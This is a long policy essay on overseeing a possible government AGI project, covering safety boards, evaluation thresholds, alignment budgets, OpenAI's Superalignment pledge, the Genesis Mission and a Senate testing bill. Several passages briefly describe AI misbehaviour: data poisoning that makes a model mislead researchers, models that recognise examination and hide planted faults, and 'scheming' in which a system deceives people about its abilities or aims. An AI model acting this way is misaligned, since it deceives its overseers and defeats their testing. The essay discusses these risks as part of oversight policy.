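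Access became a problem too, although the law requires the Department of Energy to let the board into its facilities. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), an article on a campaigning website, accused the department of keeping the board's inspectors out of weapons sites, including Los Alamos. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported a similar complaint about Nevada's nuclear site, almost certainly from the same board. Its chair had told Congress that the board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. These are one side's accounts, and the department may have had security reasons. An AGI board would need similar access to full test results, the schedule of training runs and the records of what models had done.

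Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be in a stronger position than the DNFSB. Weapons sites can keep operating while the DNFSB has vacant seats and lacks documents, but the AGI project would need its board's approval. Board members could refuse to vote for a safety case they were not allowed to read in full.

Secrecy would still limit the review to a few people with clearances. Board members would not answer to the project's managers, which satisfies the basic test of independence, but the president who appointed them would probably want the project to succeed. Outside scientists could not check the board's reasoning. An inspector general's reports to Congress would help a little, since the public could read redacted versions.

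### Whether anyone can set the thresholds in advance

A test threshold such as five escapes out of ten is fairly easy to write down, and a manager who wants to continue cannot easily argue about what it means. Deciding which score corresponds to an intolerable danger is much harder, and many existing tests measure abilities far below that level. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop "limit evals", which would measure whether a model could cause large-scale damage, for instance by guiding an amateur through the whole process of making and using a biological weapon. These would be expensive, and until they exist she would set the reporting thresholds very low. If it became clear that a reliable science of testing would not arrive in time, she would treat that as a reason to pause.

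A limit on risk itself, such as one chance in 10,000 of losing control, is more doubtful. Engineers can base estimates for a reactor partly on the failure records of pumps, valves and earlier plants. Nobody has such records for systems more capable than people, so two competent teams could give estimates that differ by a factor of 100. The board might then have to choose which team to believe. A numerical limit would still force the teams to state their assumptions, as the Los Alamos physicists did in 1946, but it could not settle on its own whether the risk was low enough.

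The power of individual staff to call a halt is the design's best protection against dangers nobody thought to list, because staff can act on a suspicion even when no listed capability has appeared.

The thresholds also need protection from later changes. The paper cites changing reporting requirements as an example of a low-risk decision that a simple majority could take. Three members of a five-member board, possibly all from the president's party, could therefore relax the rules on what must be reported to the board. It would be safer to let a simple majority tighten the rules and require a supermajority to loosen them.

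### Costs the paper leaves open

Hastings-Woodhouse does not estimate what the seven features would cost or how many people they would need, and reserves no share of money or compute for alignment. The board would probably be cheap. The DNFSB's budget was $42 million in fiscal 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*. The large costs would come from limit evals, new chips for verification, enough reviewers to keep up with automated research, and alignment itself. She wants a separate team for each line of alignment research because nobody knows which will succeed, and each team would need computers for its experiments.

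The checkpoints would partly make up for this. A director who cannot start the next run without a safety case has a strong reason to fund the work needed to produce one. But the director would have more reason to fund research likely to satisfy the board soon. A team studying a problem that may not matter for another two generations of models would still have to ask the director for compute, and the director could refuse.

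## What an alignment share would amount to in money and compute

The value of a percentage share depends on the project's total budget. The Centre for Future Generations proposed a European laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over three years. It wanted at least 25% of that to go to foundational research, which is at least about €2.5 billion a year. One per cent of a project as large, relative to today's economy, as the American space effort of the 1960s would work out to about $2.4 billion a year. The two research budgets would be similar, although promising 25% would sound far more serious about safety than promising 1%.

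Alignment's share of a project can also differ depending on whether it is measured in money, compute or staff. Suppose a project spends $85 billion on compute and $15 billion on staff, and the alignment team gets $5 billion for staff and 3% of the compute, worth $2.55 billion. Alignment then has 33% of the staff budget, 3% of the compute and about 8% of the total money, and the director could truthfully quote any of these figures. The compute share matters most for experiments on large models, and the staff share matters most for finding mistakes in safety cases.

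The date on which the chips are counted also matters, because AI developers add them so quickly. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when it commits 20% of them to alignment, and its total number of chips then quadruples every year. The company could keep its commitment by leaving those 20,000 chips in place, but they would make up only 5% of the total after one year and just over 1% after two.

### How large a project could get

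Berg and Ho estimated how large a national AI project could be in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (July 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. They assumed that the US government would start the project, pool private companies' AI computers, and spend about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They did not recommend such a project or predict that it would happen.

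Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today. Their figure for Apollo, 0.8% or about $244 billion, covers all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service gives 0.4% for Apollo alone, which took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in its peak year. Those numbers imply that all of NASA took about 0.6% of GDP, or about $183 billion today, so $244 billion looks rather high for an Apollo-sized project.

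Their calculation for the larger budget goes as follows:

- The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware.
- In the first year, each dollar of hardware buys 22 billion operations per second, the rate for Nvidia's H100 chip. This improves by 30% a year.
- The chips train one model for 100 days, at 40% of their top speed. Less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations.

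The result is a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. By simple arithmetic, the $122 billion budget would pay for a run half that size. As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project took over most of the AI chips in the United States. That gave the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest run they knew of.

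Such a cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply this, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. But they seem to have assumed that chips running at 40% of their top speed draw only 40% of their full power, and such chips can draw much more. In the worst case, with every chip at full power, the cluster would need about 18 gigawatts (arithmetic), more than the planned gas plants could supply.

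Chips are the tighter limit. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply, and a buyer this large would push up prices. Engineers also have to run smaller experiments before starting a huge training run, and some of these must be done one after another, no matter how many chips the project owns. The 2027 date assumed three years of spending, so a project that started now could meet it only by taking over computers that companies have already bought.

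Scaling a past project's cost by its share of GDP gives a much larger sum than the usual inflation adjustment. Ord's figure for the whole Manhattan Project, 0.75% of one year's GDP, works out to about $229 billion today, almost ten times the $24 billion that Hammond quoted. For Apollo, the Congressional Research Service gives $98 billion in 2008 dollars, while The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* gives about $290 billion in 2025 dollars for spending up to the first landing alone. Dreier, who compiled data for the society, puts the wider lunar effort at $326 billion after inflation, or $717 billion as an equal share of the 2020 economy. A proposal that asks for "an Apollo program" could therefore mean very different amounts of money.

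### Whether only a state could pay

The argument that only a government could afford an AGI project is less plausible than it was a few years ago. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), in January 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of at least $640 billion for the year. After first-quarter earnings, the total was about $725 billion. Amazon and Alphabet each raised their plans by about $20 billion between January and July, and at the end of October the four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion.

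This is about three times Berg and Ho's larger budget and six times their smaller one. Amazon alone planned $220 billion. SpaceX has planned $278 billion for data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

The comparison somewhat overstates what the companies spend on developing AI, because capital spending includes things other than AI and many of the chips serve customers instead of training new models. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a projection of nearly $600 billion for AI investment in the United States this year, which is still well above $244 billion. The money is also divided among rivals. Berg and Ho calculated that merging the companies' computers would give one project four to five times as much compute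 as the largest existing project, with no extra spending.

The companies are also close to the limit of what they can fund from their own earnings. In the first nine months of 2026, the four invested $496.7 billion while their businesses generated $498 billion in cash, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares. A government could borrow for longer and would not have to show a profit, so it could keep investing even if private investors lost confidence.

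So the claim is false for a project of the size Berg and Ho describe, though it might be true for one several times larger. There is a stronger case for spending public money on things the companies have little reason to buy. Customers pay for more capable models, but hardly anyone pays for a six-month pause or for research on a problem that will first matter in 2030. A state contributing a few billion dollars will change more by funding these than by adding 1% to the supply of data centres.

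A government may not need to pay for the whole project to gain authority over it. A bill before the US Senate would make certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a public fund, which would get votes and board seats. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the US government demanded a "golden share", which can carry a veto over major company decisions. Officials could write a similar share in an AI company to include the power to halt a training run.

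### What became of OpenAI's 20%

The best-known alignment share came from a company, OpenAI. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

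Less than a year later, OpenAI dissolved the team, which had about 25 members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never come close to receiving 20%. They said the team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

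The wording made the promise easy to break. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The first reading gives four times as much as the second. Under the third, the company could have allocated very little for three years and still claimed to be on schedule.

The purpose of the 20% was also open to interpretation. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so it had not strictly promised all of the compute to Superalignment. But it described the new work as additional to its efforts to make current products safe. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported that on 31 July 2024, OpenAI replied to a letter from five senators, saying it would uphold its promise of 20% for "safety-related research" over several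 years. That phrase could cover work to stop a chatbot from giving medical advice. The senators' letter, printed in the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, had more usefully asked what the share was if it was not 20%.

How much money and compute an alignment team gets may also depend on who asks for it. Sutskever took part in the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble in getting compute then got worse, because it had lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its allocation. Another source said the team had had trouble from the start. In either case, a government project could do better by giving the alignment team its own chips outright, publishing the number, and letting the team appeal to someone other than the director.

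Later in 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This is a higher percentage than OpenAI's, but it applies to research budgets rather than compute. If a company counts its data centres as capital spending, a third of its research budget could be worth less than a fifth of its compute.

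### Public money for alignment today

The obvious public benchmark is the Alignment Project, a fund led by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the fund began in July 2025 with £15 million. At launch it also offered £5 million in cloud-computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now puts the first round at over £27 million for more than 60 projects, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million. GovConExec values the fund at more than $36.3 million.

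Even this is partly private money, since OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds belong to the coalition behind it. It also isn't a regular budget. In February 2026 GovConExec reported that a second round would probably open in the summer, but the institute has since written that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the institute itself has about £66 million a year, while its American equivalent has $10 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million. Such bodies mostly test models, and a test can detect misalignment without showing how to fix it.

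The table applies three alignment shares to Berg and Ho's two budgets. All of its figures are calculated, and the multiples compare one year's share with the whole $36.3 million fund.

| Alignment share | Project of $122 billion a year | Multiple of the Alignment Project | Project of $244 billion a year | Multiple of the Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 billion | 34 | $2.4 billion | 67 |
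| 10% | $12.2 billion | 340 | $24.4 billion | 670 |
| 30% | $36.6 billion | 1,000 | $73.2 billion | 2,000 |

The gap in compute is even wider. One per cent of 27 million chips is 270,000, whereas the Alignment Project's cloud credits would pay for about 250 such chips for a year, at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. One per cent of a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 2 × 10²⁷, five times what Grok 3 needed. An alignment team with that share could train and analyse models larger than any that existed in early 2025, but the model it was supposed to make safe would have used 100 times as much compute as the team had.

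### How much the field could use

The alignment field is too small to spend most of this money on people. The average grant in the Alignment Project's first round was about $600,000, so even the smallest figure in the table would fund about 2,000 such grants a year. At $500,000 per person, 10% of the smaller project's budget would employ about 24,000 people. In 2024 Aschenbrenner put the number of serious researchers working on aligning superintelligence at perhaps a few dozen. The field could recruit from the rest of machine learning, but new people need supervisors, and a project that hired thousands in a year would probably produce a lot of weak work labelled as alignment.

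An alignment team can use up compute more easily than money. OpenAI's team had only about 25 people, and one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas. Interpretability work on the largest models takes a lot of compute, and so does training a model to misbehave to see whether the tests catch it. A 10% reserve might therefore be far too large for the payroll but reasonable for the chips, which is a good reason to set separate minimums for money and compute.

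A project could also reach a high percentage without doing any research. If monitoring counted as alignment and took half of the compute for internal use, as Aschenbrenner thought it might, it alone could fill a 30% share. Monitoring is worth funding, but it should have its own budget line.

Automated alignment research would change the calculation more than anything else. Once AI systems can do the research, the shortage of trained people matters much less, and the project could use almost any amount of compute reserved for alignment. The main constraint would then be checking the results. If 1,000 human reviewers could each properly assess 100 results a year, they would assess 100,000 in total. Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers would produce a thousand times as many if each produced one result a year. Other AI systems could help check the results if there were good grounds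 to trust those systems.

A share that looks generous today might also be too small once AI research is automated. If a project gave 10% of its compute to automated alignment research and the rest to automated capability research, capability research would have nine times as much compute. Aschenbrenner, however, thought that alignment might need the large majority.

The sensible amount is therefore probably modest at first and very large later, but a promise to provide resources later is the easiest kind to break. The third reading of OpenAI's pledge was a promise of this kind. A law could set a minimum share from the first day and raise it automatically when AI systems reach a stated level of skill at research. Until then, the alignment team could lend its idle chips to the rest of the project and get back the same number of hours, on hardware current at the time, when it needed them. These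 loans would speed up capability work, so a project worried about moving too fast might do better to leave some of the chips switched off.

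## What the US government has set up since November 2025

On 24 November 2025, a year after the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a race to AGI, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. Its purpose, under the Department of Energy, is to apply AI to scientific research, not to build AGI. Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project, from which the department's national laboratories partly descend.

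Other measures concern oversight of AI that private companies build. They include a 2025 Senate bill on testing advanced models, a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, and a "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced the following month.

### What the Genesis Mission is for

The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the secretary of energy to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect government supercomputers, commercial cloud computers, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

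In materials science, for example, a model might predict that a new alloy will be unusually strong. A robotic laboratory would then make a sample, instruments would measure it, and the model would use the result to improve its next prediction. The department's launch statement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), set the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science. The timeframe is a decade, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

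The secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one. The department's list grew to 26. According to a summary by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the challenges' aims include detecting nuclear threats, deploying more and better nuclear weapons, building better data centres faster, and digitising old nuclear records.

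The order does not mention AGI or superintelligence, but it places the mission within a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and promises to dramatically accelerate both the development and use of AI. The commission's 2024 recommendation had a similar motive, but its goal was AGI, while the order's goal is faster science.

### Security without alignment

The order's protective rules are mostly about security:

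- The platform must meet the standards that apply to classified information, supply chains and federal cybersecurity.
- The plan for adding data from universities, companies and other agencies must include cybersecurity measures suited to the risk.
- Outside collaborators must follow strict, uniform rules on access to data, models and computers, including export controls.
- The department must vet users and collaborators to the highest standards before they get access.

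These rules protect the platform from spies, thieves and careless partners. They would do much less to stop an AI agent from pursuing something its users had not intended. Vetting shows whether a scientist is trustworthy, but an agent the scientist starts may have access to the same data and instruments.

Forms of the word "align" occur five times in the order, each time about matching the work of agencies or researchers to the government's aims. The word "safety" does not occur. The order has a section called "Evaluation and Reporting", but it concerns the evaluation of the programme and sets no tests for AI models. Each year the secretary must report on six subjects:

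1. what the platform can do and whether it is working
2. how well the laboratories and other partners share their resources
3. who uses it, including student researchers
4. research results
5. partnerships with companies
6. any further powers or help the mission needs

The secretary could report an accident or an alarming test result under the first heading, but nothing requires it. The report goes to the president through his science adviser and his budget director, and the order does not require the secretary to send it to Congress or publish it. The first report was due by 24 November 2026.

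Authority over the work is also internal. The secretary runs the mission and may delegate daily operations to a senior political appointee, while the president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. These officials could presumably cancel a project that worried them, but the order never requires them to, and it creates no outside body to review the risks. Congress can still investigate or withhold money, but it would first have to learn of a problem.

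The lack of an alignment provision is defensible for much of the mission. A model that predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor is unlikely to have aims of its own, and researchers can test its predictions by experiment. The lack is harder to defend for general-purpose agents that write code, choose experiments and operate laboratory equipment, because their supervisors may not be able to check every step and a mistake can have physical effects.

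### What the money buys

On 22 July 2026 the government announced $5 billion for the Genesis Mission and the selection of 278 research projects. The $5 billion consists of commitments across the government and is not the cost of those projects. More than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, data and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

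| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than $320 million | First awards, to begin building the platform and advance the mission's AI |
| March 2026 | $293.76 million | Expected funding for the open call that led to the 278 projects |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Federal commitments to the wider mission |
| July 2026 | More than $800 million | Commitments from partners in the mission's consortium |

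These sums may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the last sum is support that partners, rather than the federal government, have committed through the Genesis Mission Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations. The department has separately announced a $1 billion partnership with two Japanese ministries, which makes Japan the mission's first international partner.

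The Department of Energy's open call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), offered first-phase grants of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. After six months, the department reviews each team to decide whether it may continue. Only a small fraction will go on to a three-year second phase with several times as much funding. This process regularly lets officials stop weak projects, but it assesses research progress rather than safety.

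The largest of the 278 selections, Prometheus, went straight to the second phase. Idaho National Laboratory leads the $60 million project, which, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), aims to halve reactor development time and operating costs. If the other 277 all received first-phase grants, the whole group would cost about $200 million to $270 million, which fits the call's budget and is around 5% of the $5 billion.

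Selection does not guarantee payment either. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) states that the department may still cancel negotiations for any reason. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four.

Even the full $5 billion is only about 4% of one year's spending on the smaller of the AGI projects that Berg and Ho considered, and it may be spread over several years. The government invokes the Manhattan Project to describe its programme, which takes up a far smaller share of the economy than the Manhattan Project did.

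### Reliability research among the 278 projects

The July announcement lists 18 national challenges, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid, space data and nuclear weapon components. None of them is about controlling advanced AI. The open call comes closer with a topic on cybersecurity for science that relies on AI. It asks for work on three problems:

- finding a model's weaknesses by attacking it, then strengthening it without losing too much scientific accuracy
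- checking where data came from and whether someone has tampered with it
- detecting an attack while a model is training or in use, and limiting the damage

One such attack is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips false examples into a model's training data to make it less accurate or to make it give a chosen wrong answer in particular circumstances. A poisoned model might perform normally for months and then mislead researchers about the one material the attacker cares about.

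About ten of the project titles published by the Department of Energy (2026) concern the security, robustness or trustworthiness of AI systems themselves. The University of Arizona leads PARSE, a project on resistance to attacks. Argonne National Laboratory leads SPOTTER-AI, which would trace threats using records of where data and results came from. The University of North Carolina at Charlotte leads CASCADE, a project on assurance and error handling in scientific computing. Old Dominion University is a partner in STRATOS, which would detect and limit cyberattacks on scientific AI in real time.

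One example of this work is a University of Texas at Arlington project to monitor AI used with particle accelerators and other large instruments. These instruments often run on a control system called EPICS, and their operators increasingly use AI to interpret data and guide adjustments. According to Lopez (2026), in *UTA selected for landmark DOE AI initiative*, the team will build a layer that scores the risk of each output from the AI model, blocks suspicious ones before they affect the instrument, and explains its scores so that people can supervise it. Dallas Innovates' *UTA Lands DOE Genesis Mission Award to Keep AI Honest* puts the grant at $750,000.

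This is useful safety work and includes a small, automatic form of stop authority. It should work best where engineers know the limits of normal operation. For example, if an AI model recommends a magnet current that would damage an accelerator, a monitor can check the current against the safe range. Alignment is harder when a system more capable than its supervisors proposes a research plan, because there is no such range to check the plan against.

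Some of the security research could still be useful for alignment. Looking for an attacker's back door is similar to looking for the hidden faults that alignment researchers plant in models to test their methods. A tool that works on a physics model might fail on a system that can recognise when it is being examined and hide the fault. Even so, the government would gain people and methods for examining models it does not fully trust.

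Ten reliability projects with the maximum first-phase grant would cost $7.5 million in total, under 3% of the call's expected budget. This $7.5 million is about a fifth of the British-led Alignment Project's fund, and little of it would go to alignment in the strict sense. The European Union's RAISE pilot is also mainly a programme of AI for science, but its mandate does include basic research on safe frontier systems.

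Another project on the list, at the University of Nevada, Reno, would use AI agents to help develop the safety case for nuclear waste repositories. That safety case would cover the waste, not the AI. The project could save engineers a lot of work, but the regulator would need to check the agents' reasoning as carefully as it checks the geology.

### How close the mission comes to AGI

The strongest evidence that Genesis might contribute to AGI is a topic named "AI for Scientific Reasoning" in the open call. The department wants language models that understand the principles of mathematics and science, use outside tools and work with specialised models. Agents built on these language models would form hypotheses, design experiments, analyse the data and revise their ideas. The call describes the eventual result as AI capable of independent scientific reasoning.

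A system that could do all of this across the sciences would have much of what people mean by AGI, and could probably help with AI research too. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted a board to limit how far a project automates its own research, but the Genesis order sets no such limit.

The grants are far too small to build such a system from scratch. The maximum first-phase grant is less than 0.5% of the $200 million upper estimate for training GPT-4, a model from 2023. Selected teams will instead get access to advanced models that companies supply through the platform. The mission is therefore mainly a customer for its most general systems, and it depends on whatever alignment work the suppliers have done. As a customer, the department could demand test results or a safety case before it connects a company's model to a robotic laboratory, and it could include that condition in the standard partnership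 agreements the order requires.

The mission is also much more open than the secure project that Aschenbrenner imagined. Researchers do not have to be American citizens, and foreign organisations can take part if they have skills or resources that American partners lack. The Department of Energy releases models with open weights so that scientists and AI developers can build on them. This is sensible for a model of cloud formation, but it would be a poor policy for a system near AGI because nobody could recall the weights after release.

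Genesis could become more like an AGI project without being renamed. The secretary must update its list of challenges every year, in consultation with the White House, and could try to add general-purpose AI. The platform already has computers, data, security rules and contracts with companies. A serious attempt at AGI would need far more money, so Congress could attach conditions to the funding. But if officials first redirected existing funds, the work would start under rules written for laboratory security.

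The Department of Energy's vocabulary makes such a change harder to notice. Its recent announcements refer to "Super Intelligence (SI)" where earlier ones would have referred to AI. One describes software that helps researchers build and evaluate "SI enabled systems". These systems are tools for scientific work, not superintelligence in the usual sense, so anyone looking for a government superintelligence project would need to check what a programme trains and how much compute it uses.

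### A Senate bill to put testing in the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a programme in the same department to evaluate the most advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over information such as code, training data and model weights. A company that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

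The testers would look for loss of control and for "scheming", in which a system deceives people about its abilities or aims. They would try to break the models' safeguards and, where feasible, arrange independent third-party assessments. Within about a year the secretary of energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

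The bill asks officials to prepare for a possible government takeover of companies that build AGI, but it is not itself a plan to build AGI. Its safety mandate is much stronger than the Genesis order's because it names alignment failures as things to test for. Access to weights would also solve the main problem with the research institute Ho and colleagues proposed, which would have depended on the companies' consent.

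Despite the fine, the bill provides only limited authority to stop a developer. As introduced, it requires developers to take part in the evaluation but not to pass it. A company that cooperated fully could therefore still release its model after an alarming report, unless Congress or another authority stepped in. The rule also applies at release, so it would not by itself halt a training run or a company's internal use of a dangerous system, both of which Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints cover.

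The Energy Department is a reasonable place for the programme because its laboratories have powerful computers, secure buildings and staff with clearances. Hammond suggested the department for his own project in 2023 partly for these reasons. But the department also promotes AI through Genesis, and it would be judging the models of companies that supply Genesis. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The bill would make the evaluators independent of the AI companies, but they would be more independent if they did not report to the official who runs Genesis.

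The bill would become more important if the government started its own AGI project. The department might then have to evaluate a model it had helped build, and a fine for private companies would have little effect on the department. Congress would need to extend the duties to government systems and give the final judgment to someone outside the department.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

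Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding.

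The accord is an agreement about how companies supervise themselves and, despite its title, does not set up a public AGI project. Its best feature for alignment is the outside auditor. How much the auditor can find depends on details such as who chooses and pays the firm, whether it can examine models still in training, and who may read its report. An auditor that checks only whether a company followed its own procedures could approve a dangerous model.

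A board committee could become a real check if directors let it overrule the chief executive on a training run. But its members would still owe their positions to the company, and a pause could cost shareholders billions of dollars. The 2013 racing model suggests the accord might still help, because each of the six competitors has less reason to cut its precautions if it can see that the others are keeping to the same ones. An auditor's report could provide that evidence. But any company can drop its promise without penalty, and the promise is least dependable when a company is about to fall behind.

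On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The name and the appointment don't show whether the force will build AI systems, regulate the companies that build them or only advise the president. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests coordination and advice more than running a laboratory.

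Clayton's position would be well suited to finding out whether China has an AGI project and how far it has got. The public case for racing China to AGI has rested on thin evidence, and the intelligence agencies are better placed than anyone to gather more. Hastings-Woodhouse gave this task to a separate geopolitics division. Judging whether a model is safe to train further takes different expertise, and an official whose main work is watching foreign rivals may give too much weight to the danger of falling behind. If the force gains influence over the companies' training decisions, it will need technical reviewers who can disagree with its head and still have access to the president.
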